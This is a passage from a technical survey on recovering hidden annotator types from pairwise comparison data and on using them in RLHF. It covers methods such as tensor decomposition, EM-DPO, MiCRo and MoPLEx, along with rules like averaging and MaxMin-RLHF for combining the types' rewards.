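Shah and Song (2018), in *Learning RUMs*, also group annotators before estimating scores, but they keep each annotator's whole row of outcomes. They record a missing judgement as 0 and the two possible outcomes as +1/2 and −1/2. They use a singular value decomposition to split the matrix of rows into simple patterns of decreasing strength, and delete every pattern weaker than a threshold. They then link any two annotators whose cleaned rows are close enough, and each connected set of annotators becomes a group.

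This procedure works for any *random utility model*, not just BTL. In such a model, a person adds random noise to each item's value and ranks the items by their totals. Different types can follow different models. The procedure also allows all of a person's comparisons to come from a single ranking. Comparisons that share an item are then dependent, which violates Oh and Shah's independence assumption.

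This generality requires more data. The proof needs about r^0.5 · n^5.5 · log n comparisons in total, or n⁴ in a particularly favourable case. The tensor method's bound grows more slowly with n wherever it applies, but it requires r to be much smaller than n^(2/7). Shah and Song point out that their bound is lower than the tensor method's when there are about as many types as items, but the tensor bound doesn't apply in that case.

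Each person must also judge a large share of the pairs, about 65 percent for 100 items and two types, ignoring constant factors. The experiments used only synthetic data. With 30 items and 100 types, the algorithm found the groups at low noise, found some of them at medium noise and failed at high noise.

### Estimating everyone's rewards together

Predicting individual choices may not require identifying the groups. If each row of a matrix holds one annotator's rewards, r types give only r different rows, so the matrix has rank at most r. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, look for a matrix that makes the observed choices probable and has a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. Penalising this sum drives small singular values to zero, which favours a low rank. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also globally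 best.

For n items, m annotators and a preference matrix of rank r, the method provably needs a total number of comparisons that grows like r(n + m) log(n + m). Such a matrix has about r(n + m) free parameters, and there is also a proof that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. For 100 items, 1,000 annotators and two types of annotator, the formula gives about 15 comparisons per annotator, ignoring constant factors.

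This method handles exactly opposed types easily, because their rewards form a matrix of rank one. It also works when people fall along a continuum, as long as a few underlying tastes explain most of the variation. Negahban and colleagues also allow separate categories of items, such as cars and phones, with no comparisons between categories. A person's preferences in one category can still help predict their preferences in the other.

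The method produces a list of rewards for each annotator, not a set of types with mixing weights, so a developer who wants types still has to cluster these lists. The guarantee covers only the error averaged over annotators, so the method could get all the rewards wrong for a minority type that makes up 2 percent of the population and still have a small average error. The error bound also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, though simulations suggest that the actual error grows at most linearly.

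### Maximum likelihood with a good start

The most common way to fit mixtures in practice is expectation-maximisation (EM), which needs good starting values. Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, use clustering to choose these values. Their method takes full rankings as data.

1. Turn each ranking into a row of pairwise outcomes, reduce the rows to their strongest patterns, and sort them into groups with k-means.
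2. Within each group, calculate how often each item ranks above each other item. Convert these rates to log-odds and find the rewards whose differences fit them best.
3. Use the current scores to calculate the probability that each ranking came from each type.
4. Re-estimate each type's scores from all the rankings, weighted by these probabilities. This step uses a random walk similar to Rank Centrality's.
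5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

Suppose someone in the running example ranks the answers 2, 1, 3. This order has probability 3/20 under type A and 3/10 under type B, so the ranking counts as one third type A and two thirds type B. Splitting uncertain cases this way avoids much of the distortion from putting people in the wrong group.

Nguyen and Zhang prove that the starting point is accurate when the types are equally common and differ on enough of the items. The guarantee requires the number of rankings to grow like r² · n · log n, multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. For the EM steps that follow, they have only the standard result that EM reaches a point where it stops improving.

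The tests used real rankings, including votes in Irish elections and preferences among ten kinds of sushi. On the sushi data, the method gave unseen rankings an average log-probability of −13.6, compared with between −13.8 and −14.0 for three other versions of EM and −15.1 for random guessing. The advantage was larger with 100 films, where the method scored −326 and the two competing methods that finished scored −330 and −332. It also took less than half as long as the faster of those two.

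The film rankings are partly artificial, because most people had rated only some of the films and Nguyen and Zhang filled in the missing ratings with a low-rank model before ranking the films. This builds in the kind of structure that mixture models are designed to find. Nobody knows the true types in any of these datasets, so the results measure how well the models predict rankings, not whether they recover real groups.

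### Mixtures of central rankings

The *Mallows model* describes a type by a central ranking instead of scores. A ranking becomes less probable by a fixed factor for each pair it orders differently from the central ranking. Mao and Wu (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, prove that for a fixed number of types, the central rankings can be found exactly from a number of full rankings that grows only like log n. In earlier guarantees, this number grew like a power of n.

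With one type, a majority vote on each pair is enough to recover the central ranking, and the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of rankings. Two types with reversed central rankings cancel out on single pairs, as opposed BTL types do, but two comparisons from the same ranking distinguish the types.

The data requirement is only logarithmic partly because the task is easier. Each ranking contains an outcome for every pair, the method recovers an order but no scores, and the proof assumes the noise level is known and equal for all types. The Mallows model also guarantees a clear majority for every pair within a type, whereas BTL allows near ties because two scores can be arbitrarily close.

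### The guarantees on one scale

Papers in this area report data requirements in different units. Oh and Shah count annotators across all types, which is equivalent to counting comparisons if each annotator makes a fixed number of them. Their total for the tensor method is r^3.5 · n³, or r^2.5 · n³ for each of the r types. Wu and colleagues give the tensor method's requirement as r^1.5 · n³ per type, which is too low by a factor of r. Their own bound is also per type, so multiplying it by r gives the total.

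All figures in the table are totals. The example assumes two types, 100 items and, where that number matters, 1,000 annotators. It ignores constants, so differences of a few times aren't meaningful, but some of the gaps are much larger.

| Method | Total data in the guarantee | Example | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor decomposition (Oh and Shah) | r^3.5 · n³ · (log n)⁴ comparisons | 5 billion | Each type's scores and weight |
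| Net-win clustering (Wu and colleagues) | r² · max(n, m) · log n · (log m)² comparisons | 900,000 | Most annotators' groups and scores |
| Singular-value clustering (Shah and Song) | r^0.5 · n^5.5 · log n comparisons | 650 billion | Every annotator's group |
| Nuclear norm (Negahban and colleagues) | r(n + m) · log(n + m) comparisons | 15,000 | Each annotator's rewards, on average |
| Clustering to start EM (Nguyen and Zhang) | r² · n · log n full rankings, times a slowly growing factor | 1,800 rankings | Each type's scores |

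A full ranking of 100 items contains 4,950 pairwise outcomes, so 1,800 rankings contain about 9 million. Clustering is simpler and has the better guarantee when each person gives hundreds of judgements. With only three or four per person, clustering by type fails, and the tensor method is the only one in the table designed to recover the types' scores from such sparse data.

### Recent work and real data

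Work from 2026 addresses related questions more than how much data the tensor method needs. *MoPLEx* (2026) estimates mixtures of Plackett-Luce models from rankings of candidate responses, and analyses when such a mixture is identifiable. Two different mixtures of k types can give every ranking the same probability only if some set of at most 2k distinct Plackett-Luce models is linearly dependent, so proving that no such set exists rules this out. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) places no restriction on how users' preferences vary, rather than assuming that users fall into a few types.

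Oh and Shah report no experiments on synthetic or real data. The later papers on clustering and EM test their own methods, either alone or against algorithms other than Oh and Shah's. There seems to be no published test of the full two-step method on real comparisons, so how much data it needs in practice is unknown. Nguyen and Zhang mention tensor decomposition only as a possible future way to start EM, which is how the Tensor-EM method already uses it for yes-or-no data. That combination could suit sparse comparisons, since the tensor step doesn't have to classify individual annotators.

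## Hidden types in reward models for language

Oh and Shah's method needs a fixed list of answers that many people compare. In a language dataset, almost every row has a new prompt and two new responses, so most pairs have judgements from only one or a few people. Each entry of the second-moment matrix averages the judgements of everyone who compared the same two pairs, and here that is usually one person or nobody. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the matrix larger without making any entry more accurate.

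Clustering the raw rows fails for the same reason. Two annotators who never judged the same pair have no entries in common, so their rows can't show whether they agree. Counting net wins doesn't help either, because each response appears in so few comparisons.

### From a table of scores to a function

Researchers avoid this problem by giving each type a reward function, which computes a score from the text, instead of a list of scores. In the running example, we could describe each answer by two features: whether it is short and whether it is thorough. Answers 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A type's reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights (log 3, 0) for type A and (0, log 3) for type B. This reproduces the scores (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1) and covers any new answer whose features we can judge. We can now learn something about which emails someone would like from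 their choice between two summaries.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) fits mixtures of Plackett-Luce models in robotics, where each type is a reward function. Earlier theory covered only a discrete set of items.

The function can be wrong, however. A table can hold any BTL preferences over its answers, but these two features can't represent someone who likes short answers to factual questions and thorough answers about health. A neural network can learn such patterns, but the identifiability results described earlier don't apply to neural rewards, because they cover only fixed items or rewards that are linear in known features.

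### What the datasets record

A developer can use reward functions to compare people who judged different pairs, but only if the data show which judgements came from the same person. The public HH-RLHF files don't show this, because each record contains only a preferred and a rejected conversation. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 keep several people's labels for each pair, but having several labels per pair isn't enough to link one person's judgements across pairs.

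PRISM and Community Alignment link each comparison to the person who made it. The 200 Community Alignment users that Eldagla and colleagues studied had made a median of 225 comparisons each. Reddit TL;DR, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts, has far more data per person. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* reports 92,900 training comparisons by 53 workers with ID numbers, an average of about 1,750 each.

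The tensor method suits the opposite kind of data, because it needs a great many people but only three judgements from each. With 53 annotators, the estimated share of a group that makes up half the population would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even if every annotator were sorted into the correct type. About 7 percent of samples this size would include no one from a group with a 5 percent share.

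Clustering should work better when each person has given so many judgements. The same study tried it on 21 of the workers, fitting a reward model together with a vector for each worker and splitting the workers into two groups by their vectors. A pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1 percent of the time, and separate models for the two groups were right 53.2 and 52.7 percent of the time. The pooled model did little better than chance, so it had hardly learned what the workers agree on, and the comparison is a weak test of whether they disagree.

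The workers' vectors show little sign of groups. The study has 40 workers, each with a vector of 16 numbers, and the most extreme similarities it lists are 0.68 and −0.73. Among 40 random vectors of 16 numbers, we would expect about two pairs to be at least that similar or opposed.

Two further assumptions can fail even when a dataset has annotator IDs. Oh and Shah assume that annotators receive pairs at random, and Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the prompts a person sees don't depend on the person's type. These assumptions are reasonable if a developer assigns the prompts, but in PRISM and Chatbot Arena people write their own. If one type asks most of the programming questions, the mixing weights differ by topic, and a model with fixed weights may confuse type with topic.

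The developer also has to choose the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several numbers and compared the results on validation data from each known group. They chose four for both datasets, although one dataset had only three types. Outside a simulation, a developer would need extensive data from a varied set of people to make this comparison.

### EM-DPO: one language model for each type

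EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues also used in their experiment with three-way choices, keeps a separate copy of the language model for each hidden type. As in ordinary DPO, each copy defines a reward through its own probabilities. Model πₐ implies that someone of type a picks response y⁺ over y⁻ with probability

Pₐ(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(β log(πₐ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(πₐ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

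Training alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each annotator i is to belong to each type:

γᵢₐ = qₐ ∏ⱼ Pₐ(choice j of annotator i) / Σ_b q_b ∏ⱼ P_b(choice j of annotator i).

The second step sets each mixing weight qₐ to the average of γᵢₐ over all annotators, and trains each model to maximise

Σᵢ γᵢₐ Σⱼ log Pₐ(choice j of annotator i).

This is DPO with a weight on every comparison. Suppose someone in the running example picks answer 2 over answer 1 and then over answer 3. These choices have probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 under type A and 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 under type B. Both comparisons then get weight 2/11 when training type A's model and 9/11 when training type B's.

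The product over j uses the annotator IDs. Without them, every comparison would be treated as coming from a different person, and the method would run into the limits on anonymous data. If all the copies begin as the same model with equal mixing weights, every γᵢₐ is equal, so the copies all receive the same training and remain identical. The team therefore starts from groups found by k-means clustering. It warns that the procedure may still settle at a saddle point, where the updates stop although better solutions exist nearby.

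The main test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion polls from many countries. The team simulated 1,500 people, with 15 percent from Britain, 20 percent from Indonesia, 30 percent from Mexico and 35 percent from Pakistan. Each person answered 32 questions, choosing each answer with probability equal to its share in their country's poll. The rejected response was picked at random from the other options. This fits the BTL model exactly, with the poll shares as scores. For example, 84 percent of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13 percent opposed it, so support beats opposition with probability 84/97.

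The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. The last column weights the countries by their shares of the population.

| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
| k-means, then DPO for each cluster | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
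| Separate models, countries known | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 74.8 |

EM-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan but worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Overall it gained 0.3 points, much less than the sampling error. The comparison slightly favours EM-DPO, because the team chose the best EM-DPO model for each country. But knowing everyone's country would have gained only 0.9 points, so there was little to gain from finding hidden groups in this dataset.

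EM-DPO had a clearer lead in reward margins, where it averaged higher than the models trained with known countries. Higher margins without higher accuracy probably mean that the models became more confident. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within countries, but the simulation contains none, because two people from the same country answer every question from the same probabilities.

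Real poll respondents would be harder to sort, because even within a country, someone's view on one political question usually helps predict their view on another. The simulated people's answers are independent within each country. The results also don't show whether EM-DPO recovered the four population shares.

### MiCRo: reward heads that depend on the prompt

Many datasets lack annotator IDs, so some methods assign a type to each comparison instead of each person. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use one language model with several *heads*, which are small final layers that each turn the same internal representation into a different reward. A *router*, a small network that reads the prompt, gives head k the weight fₖ(x). The predicted probability of the recorded choice is

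Σ fₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻)).

This is a BTL mixture whose weights depend on the prompt. One term in the loss makes the recorded choices more probable, and a second pushes the weights towards equality so that no single head dominates. The heads and the router are trained on top of a fixed 3-billion-parameter reward model.

To motivate several heads, Shen and colleagues prove that a single BTL reward model has an error that no amount of data or model capacity can remove. For one pair of responses, the reasoning goes as follows. A model that knows each annotator's type can predict that type's true choice probability pₐ, while a single model must give everyone the same prediction p. The extra training cost is the average KL divergence between the two, which is at least twice the average of (pₐ − p)². Whatever p is, this average is at least ρK times the variance of the pₐ, where K is the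 number of types, ρ is the smallest mixing weight, and the variance counts all types equally. So

extra cost ≥ 2ρK · Var(pₐ).

For answers 1 and 2 in the running example, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, with variance 1/16. The bound is 0.125, close to the true extra loss of 0.131.

This argument applies to any prediction made without knowing the annotator's type, not just one from the BTL formula. Even the correct mixture model predicts 1/2 for this pair. The result therefore shows the value of knowing who is asking, and several heads don't provide that knowledge by themselves. The printed theorem also averages each type's probabilities over random pairs before taking the variance. If both responses come independently from the same language model, every type's average is 1/2 by symmetry and the bound is zero. Working pair by pair, as above, avoids this problem.

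Shen and colleagues tested the method with rating attributes instead of groups of people. HelpSteer2 has ratings for five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. RPR, a dataset that states a criterion for each comparison, covers nine, including clarity and humour. The team turned each attribute's ratings into choices, removed the training pairs on which all the attributes agreed, and mixed the rest without labelling each choice with its attribute.

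When the team picked the best head for each attribute, accuracy averaged 92.1 percent on RPR and 81.1 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9 and 76.3 percent for a single reward model. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best head on the test data, from ten heads for RPR and five for HelpSteer2. In the full RPR results, most heads fall into two opposed groups, which suggests that the method found a broad divide between precise and imaginative writing rather than nine separate attributes. One head was right on all 53 clarity pairs but on only a third of the creativity pairs, while another was right on 9 percent of the clarity pairs and 86 percent of the creativity pairs.

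Someone still has to decide which head to use. In a second stage, the router also reads a short description of what the user wants, and the team trains it on 50 labelled pairs per attribute. For each pair, the training target multiplies a head's old weight by

exp(−Lₖ/τ),

where Lₖ is minus the logarithm of the probability that head k gave to the recorded choice. With τ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, as in EM-DPO. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, which raises each probability to at least the thousandth power. Nearly all the weight then goes to whichever head fits that pair best, and the router learns to predict the winning head from the description.

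With this router, accuracy was 82.2 percent on RPR and 78.3 percent on HelpSteer2. The RPR result was 16 points higher than a single model's, but the single model didn't get the description and had trained only on pairs where the attributes conflict. After training on a general collection of about 700,000 comparisons, a single model reached 80.0 percent on the same RPR test and MiCRo reached 81.1.

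In these experiments, choosing too few heads lowered accuracy, but choosing too many did little harm. The number of types therefore matters less for prediction, and the number of heads shouldn't count as an estimate of how many groups exist.

### MoPLEx: adding responses to the ranking

*MoPLEx* fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models by the same two alternating steps as EM-DPO, but it assigns types to individual rankings. It starts from the exceptions to identifiability described earlier, which arise when there are k types and people rank fewer than 2k responses. Ruling out these exceptions would require at least eight responses per ranking for four types and 24 for twelve, though typical types may still be identifiable with fewer.

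Asking people to rank 24 responses is impractical, so the method has the base language model write extra ones and places them, unordered, below the responses that people ranked. If Z is the sum of the extra responses' scores, a type with scores wᵢ gives the order 1, 2, …, m the probability

∏ₜ wₜ / (wₜ + … + wₘ + Z).

Reward models trained on each criterion ranked over 81 percent of the generated responses below the existing ones, and none in the top two positions. Placing all the generated responses below the existing ones is therefore a reasonable approximation, though it misplaces nearly a fifth of them.

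The paper proves that rankings of the enlarged set identify the types under certain conditions. But the proof relies on how often each generated response comes first, and the algorithm always ranks generated responses last. More fundamentally, no annotator has judged the generated responses, so they can't add information about anyone's preferences.

However, the added responses can make the algorithm assign rankings to types based on which texts were compared, rather than on what the person chose. Suppose two equally common types are indifferent between two responses, so a person's choice gives no information about their type. Type A scores both responses 3, type B scores both 1, and both types score a generated response 1. The recorded order then has probability 3/7 × 3/4 = 9/28 under type A and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 under type B. The algorithm would assign the ranking to type A with probability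 66 percent, only because type A likes both texts more than the generated one.

The first test used UltraFeedback rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness. The second used pairwise choices for 12 demographic profiles from the PERSONA dataset.

| Measure | UltraFeedback | PERSONA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type, best BTL mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Correct type, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
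| Correct order of a pair, best earlier method | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Correct order of a pair, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

A single choice between two responses has only two outcomes. If the 12 profiles are equally common and the prompts and responses don't reveal the profile, no method can identify it from one choice more than 2/12, or 17 percent, of the time. The BTL mixtures' accuracy is close to that limit. An accuracy of 57 percent is possible only if the prompts or responses reveal the profile, so that result doesn't show that the method can find groups from their choices.

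This limit doesn't apply to the UltraFeedback result, because a ranking of four responses has 24 possible outcomes. Replacing the mixture with a single Plackett-Luce model lowered the accuracy on pairs from 75.0 to 65.5 percent, while leaving out the generated responses lowered it to 70.7 percent, so the mixture seems to help more than the generated responses do. Ordinary DPO predicted the truthfulness rankings slightly better than MoPLEx, though, by 72.2 to 70.5 percent.

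Computing a reward for every response under every type takes a lot of computation, so the method computes a few exactly and estimates the others from the slope of the reward function. *MoPLEx* reports an approximation error below 5 percent. This figure is an average of squared relative errors, so it corresponds to a typical error of about 22 percent for the most distant responses. The approximation still gave almost the same ranking accuracy as exact computation, with about half the memory.

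### People without fixed types

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a continuum and that types are a convenient approximation. Other methods describe each person by a vector instead of assigning them a type.

Poddar and colleagues took this approach in variational preference learning (2024). An encoder network reads some of a person's comparisons and produces a normal distribution q over their vector u. A shared reward model then scores responses with u as an additional input. Training maximises the average, over random draws of u, of

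Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺, u) − r(x, y⁻, u)),

minus a penalty for how far q is from a standard normal distribution. The encoder does the job of the γᵢₐ in EM-DPO, but it can place someone between two groups. The vectors have no fixed meaning, because rotating all of them and adjusting the reward model to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The second moment has the same ambiguity. It does no harm to predictions, but it means that a single coordinate of u can't be read as a particular taste.

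*Low-rank* models are simpler. They write person i's reward as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y),

where everyone shares the features φ and each person has their own short list of weights λᵢ. Hidden types are the special case in which λᵢ takes only a few different values. Estimating a person's weights takes more judgements than matching them to a known type, but people with unusual combinations of tastes no longer have to fit an existing group.

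It is also possible to form groups without fixing their number. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, estimate each known user's weights separately, along with how uncertain the estimate is, and pool the data of users who appear similar. With linear BTL rewards in d features, the loss from choosing a worse response than the user's favourite is at most on the order of

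√d · (1 + g√N₁) / √λ,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here g is the threshold for calling two users similar, N₁ is the number of pooled comparisons from users who really differ, and λ measures how much the pooled data reveal about the least-covered feature. If nine people with identical preferences provide equally informative data, pooling makes λ nine times as large and cuts the bound to a third. A looser threshold adds more data but risks including the wrong people. The method beat k-means on synthetic data and Reddit TL;DR, though the guarantee concerns the quality of the chosen responses and not whether the groups are correct.

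A shared set of features also has to cover what different people care about. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls this *user diversity* and requires the users' weight vectors to span every direction of φ that could change someone's best response. This holds if the average of λᵢλᵢᵀ, which has the same form as the second moment, has full rank. Kang proves that if users are diverse, a simple learner's total loss stays bounded however long it runs. Without diversity, the total loss grows at least logarithmically for a broad class of learners.

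The theorems assume that the parameters lie in a closed, bounded set and that every user's best response beats the next by a fixed margin. These assumptions appear to guarantee diversity. A model that predicts the choices of all current users closely enough must also rank each user's best response first, so any harmful error would show up in its predictions. Kang's own theorem for fixed datasets doesn't use the diversity condition. In practice, diversity probably matters most for new users. If nobody in the data cares about tone, nothing in training leads the model to learn features that describe it, and the model will poorly serve the first person who does care.

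Kang's online simulation used ten known users and 400,000 rounds, or 40,000 comparisons per user. The losses levelled off as predicted, but the experiment did not include a population without diversity for comparison. Kang also notes that the practical evidence for personalisation is mixed, and that ordinary reward models often match personalised ones.

### Adapting from examples

A large transformer might be able to infer someone's preferences just by reading a few of their past choices, without any further training. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that this fails for unfamiliar people if the model sees only which response won. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Let d be the difference between two responses' features and z the outcome, +1 or −1. The transformer averages z · d over a person's comparisons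 and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. For someone with preference vector b, that average approaches

μ(b) = average of tanh(½ b · d) · d.

Because the tanh function is curved, no single multiplier converts μ to b for everyone. With a single feature and d always equal to 1 or −1, μ is 0.46 for a person with b = 1 and 0.91 for a person with b = 3. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the right answer for the first person but gives 1.96 instead of 3 for the second.

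Sun and colleagues' claim that the task is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers, goes beyond their theorem. As long as the comparisons vary in every direction, different preference vectors give different values of μ, so the information is not lost. Ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover b with enough data.

Their solution is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, noisy evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold, and a stronger preference leads to a faster choice. The average outcome divided by the average response time is then exactly twice the reward gap, which removes the curve. In simulations, GPT-2 predicted 92.5 percent of choices by people like those in its training data, but only 69.4 percent for a type of person not in that data. Using response times changed these figures to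 90.5 and 87.5 percent.

The theory requires many people of the same known type to judge the same pairs. With that much data, the log-odds of the win rate would also give the reward gap, without response times. Response times may still be useful when there are fewer judgements. In an experiment where 42 people chose between foods, using response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar participants from 63.1 to 70.5 percent after 16 examples. Sun and colleagues didn't test language data, where the time someone takes to judge may depend mostly on the length of the responses.

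The next table compares what these methods have shown about hidden types and individual users.

| Method | What has its own type or vector | Types or users in the tests | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | Each annotator | Simulated from polls and personality traits | None for the algorithm |
| MiCRo | Each comparison | Rating attributes | None for the heads |
| MoPLEx | Each ranking | Rating criteria and constructed profiles | Identifiability, but not from the rankings it uses |
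| Variational preference learning | Each annotator | Simulated users | None |
| Clustering with known users | Each user | Synthetic data and Reddit TL;DR | Quality of the chosen responses, for linear rewards |
| Low-rank rewards | Each user | Simulated users | Bounded loss, for known users |
| In-context adaptation | Each person | Simulated users and 42 people choosing food | Correct predictions, given response times and many people of each known type |

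### Could tensor decomposition work on text?

None of these methods uses moments to find the types, and *MoPLEx* mentions tensor decomposition only as a method for classical rankings. But averaging z · d might be a way to adapt Oh and Shah's first step. This average has one entry per feature instead of one per pair, so every comparison contributes to every entry, even if nobody else judges the same pair.

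Suppose rewards are linear in known features and annotators see random pairs regardless of their type. Take two comparisons by the same annotator, with outcomes z₁ and z₂ and feature differences d₁ and d₂. Averaging over annotators gives

average of z₁z₂ d₁d₂ᵀ = Σ qₐ μₐμₐᵀ,

where μₐ is the value of μ for type a. Three comparisons by the same person give the corresponding third moment. These have the same form as M₂ and M₃, so whitening and power iteration would recover each μₐ and qₐ. The diagonal is no longer missing, because every product comes from two different comparisons. One could then solve for the preference vector that produces each μₐ, which would replace Rank Centrality.

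If the features in the running example are "short" and "thorough" and the three pairs are equally common, μ is (1/3, −1/6) for type A and (−1/6, 1/3) for type B. The two entries are that type's average net wins per comparison for answers 1 and 2. In this sense, the feature average extends the net-win count to answers that appear only once.

Several of the earlier difficulties would remain. Exactly opposed types have opposite values of μ, so they still violate the rank condition. A large reward model may have thousands of features, which would make the moments noisy and the whitening unstable unless the developer first reduced the features to a few. The averages are over people, so a dataset like Reddit TL;DR would supply only 53 independent draws from the mixture, however many comparisons each worker made.

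## Using the recovered types: averaging, protecting minorities or personalising

Suppose a developer has recovered the types and knows that half of the population has the scores (3, 1, 1) and half has (1, 3, 1). The developer still has to decide which answers a language model should give. They could use one model for everyone, which maximises either the types' average reward or the reward of whichever type does worst. They could also keep a model for each type, and either pick one at random for each request or match each user to the model for their type.

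The table applies these policies to the running example, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time. Each entry lists the percentages for the short answer, the thorough answer and answer 3.

| Policy | Half the population is type A | Three quarters is type A |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average reward | 38.8, 38.8, 22.4 | 49.6, 28.6, 21.8 |
| Protect the worst-off type | 38.8, 38.8, 22.4 | 38.8, 38.8, 22.4 |
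| Draw a type's model at random | 40, 40, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| Use the user's own type (here type A) | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 |

When the types are the same size, the first three policies barely differ from a pooled reward model, which leads to the short answer 38.5 percent of the time. Only personalising helps a type A user much. When one type is larger, averaging favours it, while the worst-off rule ignores the types' sizes.

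### Why averaging is special

Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule whose result depends on those constants is arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the problem with one answer that gives everybody a reward of 2 and another that gives 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first answer wins by 4 to 3 under *Nash welfare*, the product of the rewards, and by 2 to 1 under the worst-off rule.

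Adding 2 to every reward of the people who got 1 from the second answer changes none of their choices. But the products become 8 for the first answer and 9 for the second, and the minimums become 2 and 3, so both rules now favour the second answer. The averages still tie, at 3.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this happens with every rule except a weighted sum of the types' rewards, possibly plus a constant (an *affine* function). Let r be the list of the types' rewards for one answer, and let f(r) be the combined reward. Shifting the types' rewards by any list of constants c should leave the trained model unchanged, which requires

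f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = f(r₂) − f(r₁)

for any two answers. Write ψ(r) for f(r) − f(0). Setting c = −r₁ gives ψ(r₂) = ψ(r₁) + ψ(r₂ − r₁), so ψ of a sum is the sum of the ψs. If f is continuous or monotone, and the possible rewards cover a large enough range, ψ must be linear.

The printed theorem requires only the same ranking of answers. This condition is slightly too weak, because the exponential of the average also keeps the ranking but isn't affine. The conclusion does hold for training with a KL penalty, because the trained model then depends on the sizes of reward gaps as well as the ranking.

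The theorem doesn't determine the weights, since giving type A all the weight is also affine. Shirali and colleagues favour counting each person equally, arguing that unequal weights need a strong justification, but this is an ethical premise that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Another advantage of averaging recovered rewards is that if every type gives one answer a higher reward than another, so does the average. By contrast, Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a single linear reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons can rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator. The fit has to use the same few parameters for all pairs, so it may rank a unanimous pair wrongly to fit the others better.

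### Comparing rewards between people

The theorem lets each type's zero point vary but assumes that the types' units are comparable. The BTL model provides a common unit only by assuming that everyone's random errors have the same spread. Suppose type A's scores were (9, 1, 1) instead of (3, 1, 1). The average would then favour answer 1 over answer 2 by 0.55, whereas they tied before. This change is reasonable if type A chooses more consistently because its members care more, but much less so if they read more carefully.

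If the units were arbitrary as well, averaging would fail the same test as the other rules, because multiplying one type's rewards by a large enough number would decide any disagreement between two types in that type's favour. The only weighted sum that would pass is one that counts a single type.

One could instead rescale each type's rewards so that its least favourite answer gets 0 and its favourite gets 1. Types with scores (9, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1) would then have equal influence. But rescaling this way treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, so a mild preference about formatting can count as much as a serious objection to an insult. I don't think comparison data can settle which convention is right, since all of them fit the same choices.

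### Protecting the worst-off type

Averaging can leave a small type badly served, because a large gain for the majority outweighs its losses. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) therefore borrows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. It learns a reward rᵤ for each group u and trains one model π to maximise

minᵤ (average of rᵤ under π) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

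This rule's result depends on the zero point of each type's rewards. In the running example, adding 1 to all of type B's rewards changes nobody's choices, but it makes type A the worst-off type under every policy worth considering. The rule then returns type A's own model, which gives the short answer 60 percent of the time. Unless the developer fixes a reward network's zero points, training sets them arbitrarily, and this can change which type the rule protects.

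There are also rules between the average and the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the rewards of N people for an answer as

(1/α) · log((1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ)).

As α approaches 0 this becomes the average, and as α falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. For answer 1 in the running example, the value falls from 0.55 in the first limit to 0.41 at α = −1, and approaches 0 as α falls further. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't affect the ranking. Except at α = 0, adding it to only one type's rewards does, so these rules fail Shirali and colleagues' test.

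Taking the minimum separately for each answer also differs from *MaxMin-RLHF*. Every answer in the running example has a minimum of 0, so the answer-by-answer rule scores them all equally. *MaxMin-RLHF* compares the types' average rewards under a whole policy, so a high reward for type B on one answer can offset a low reward on another.

### Small groups and shared features

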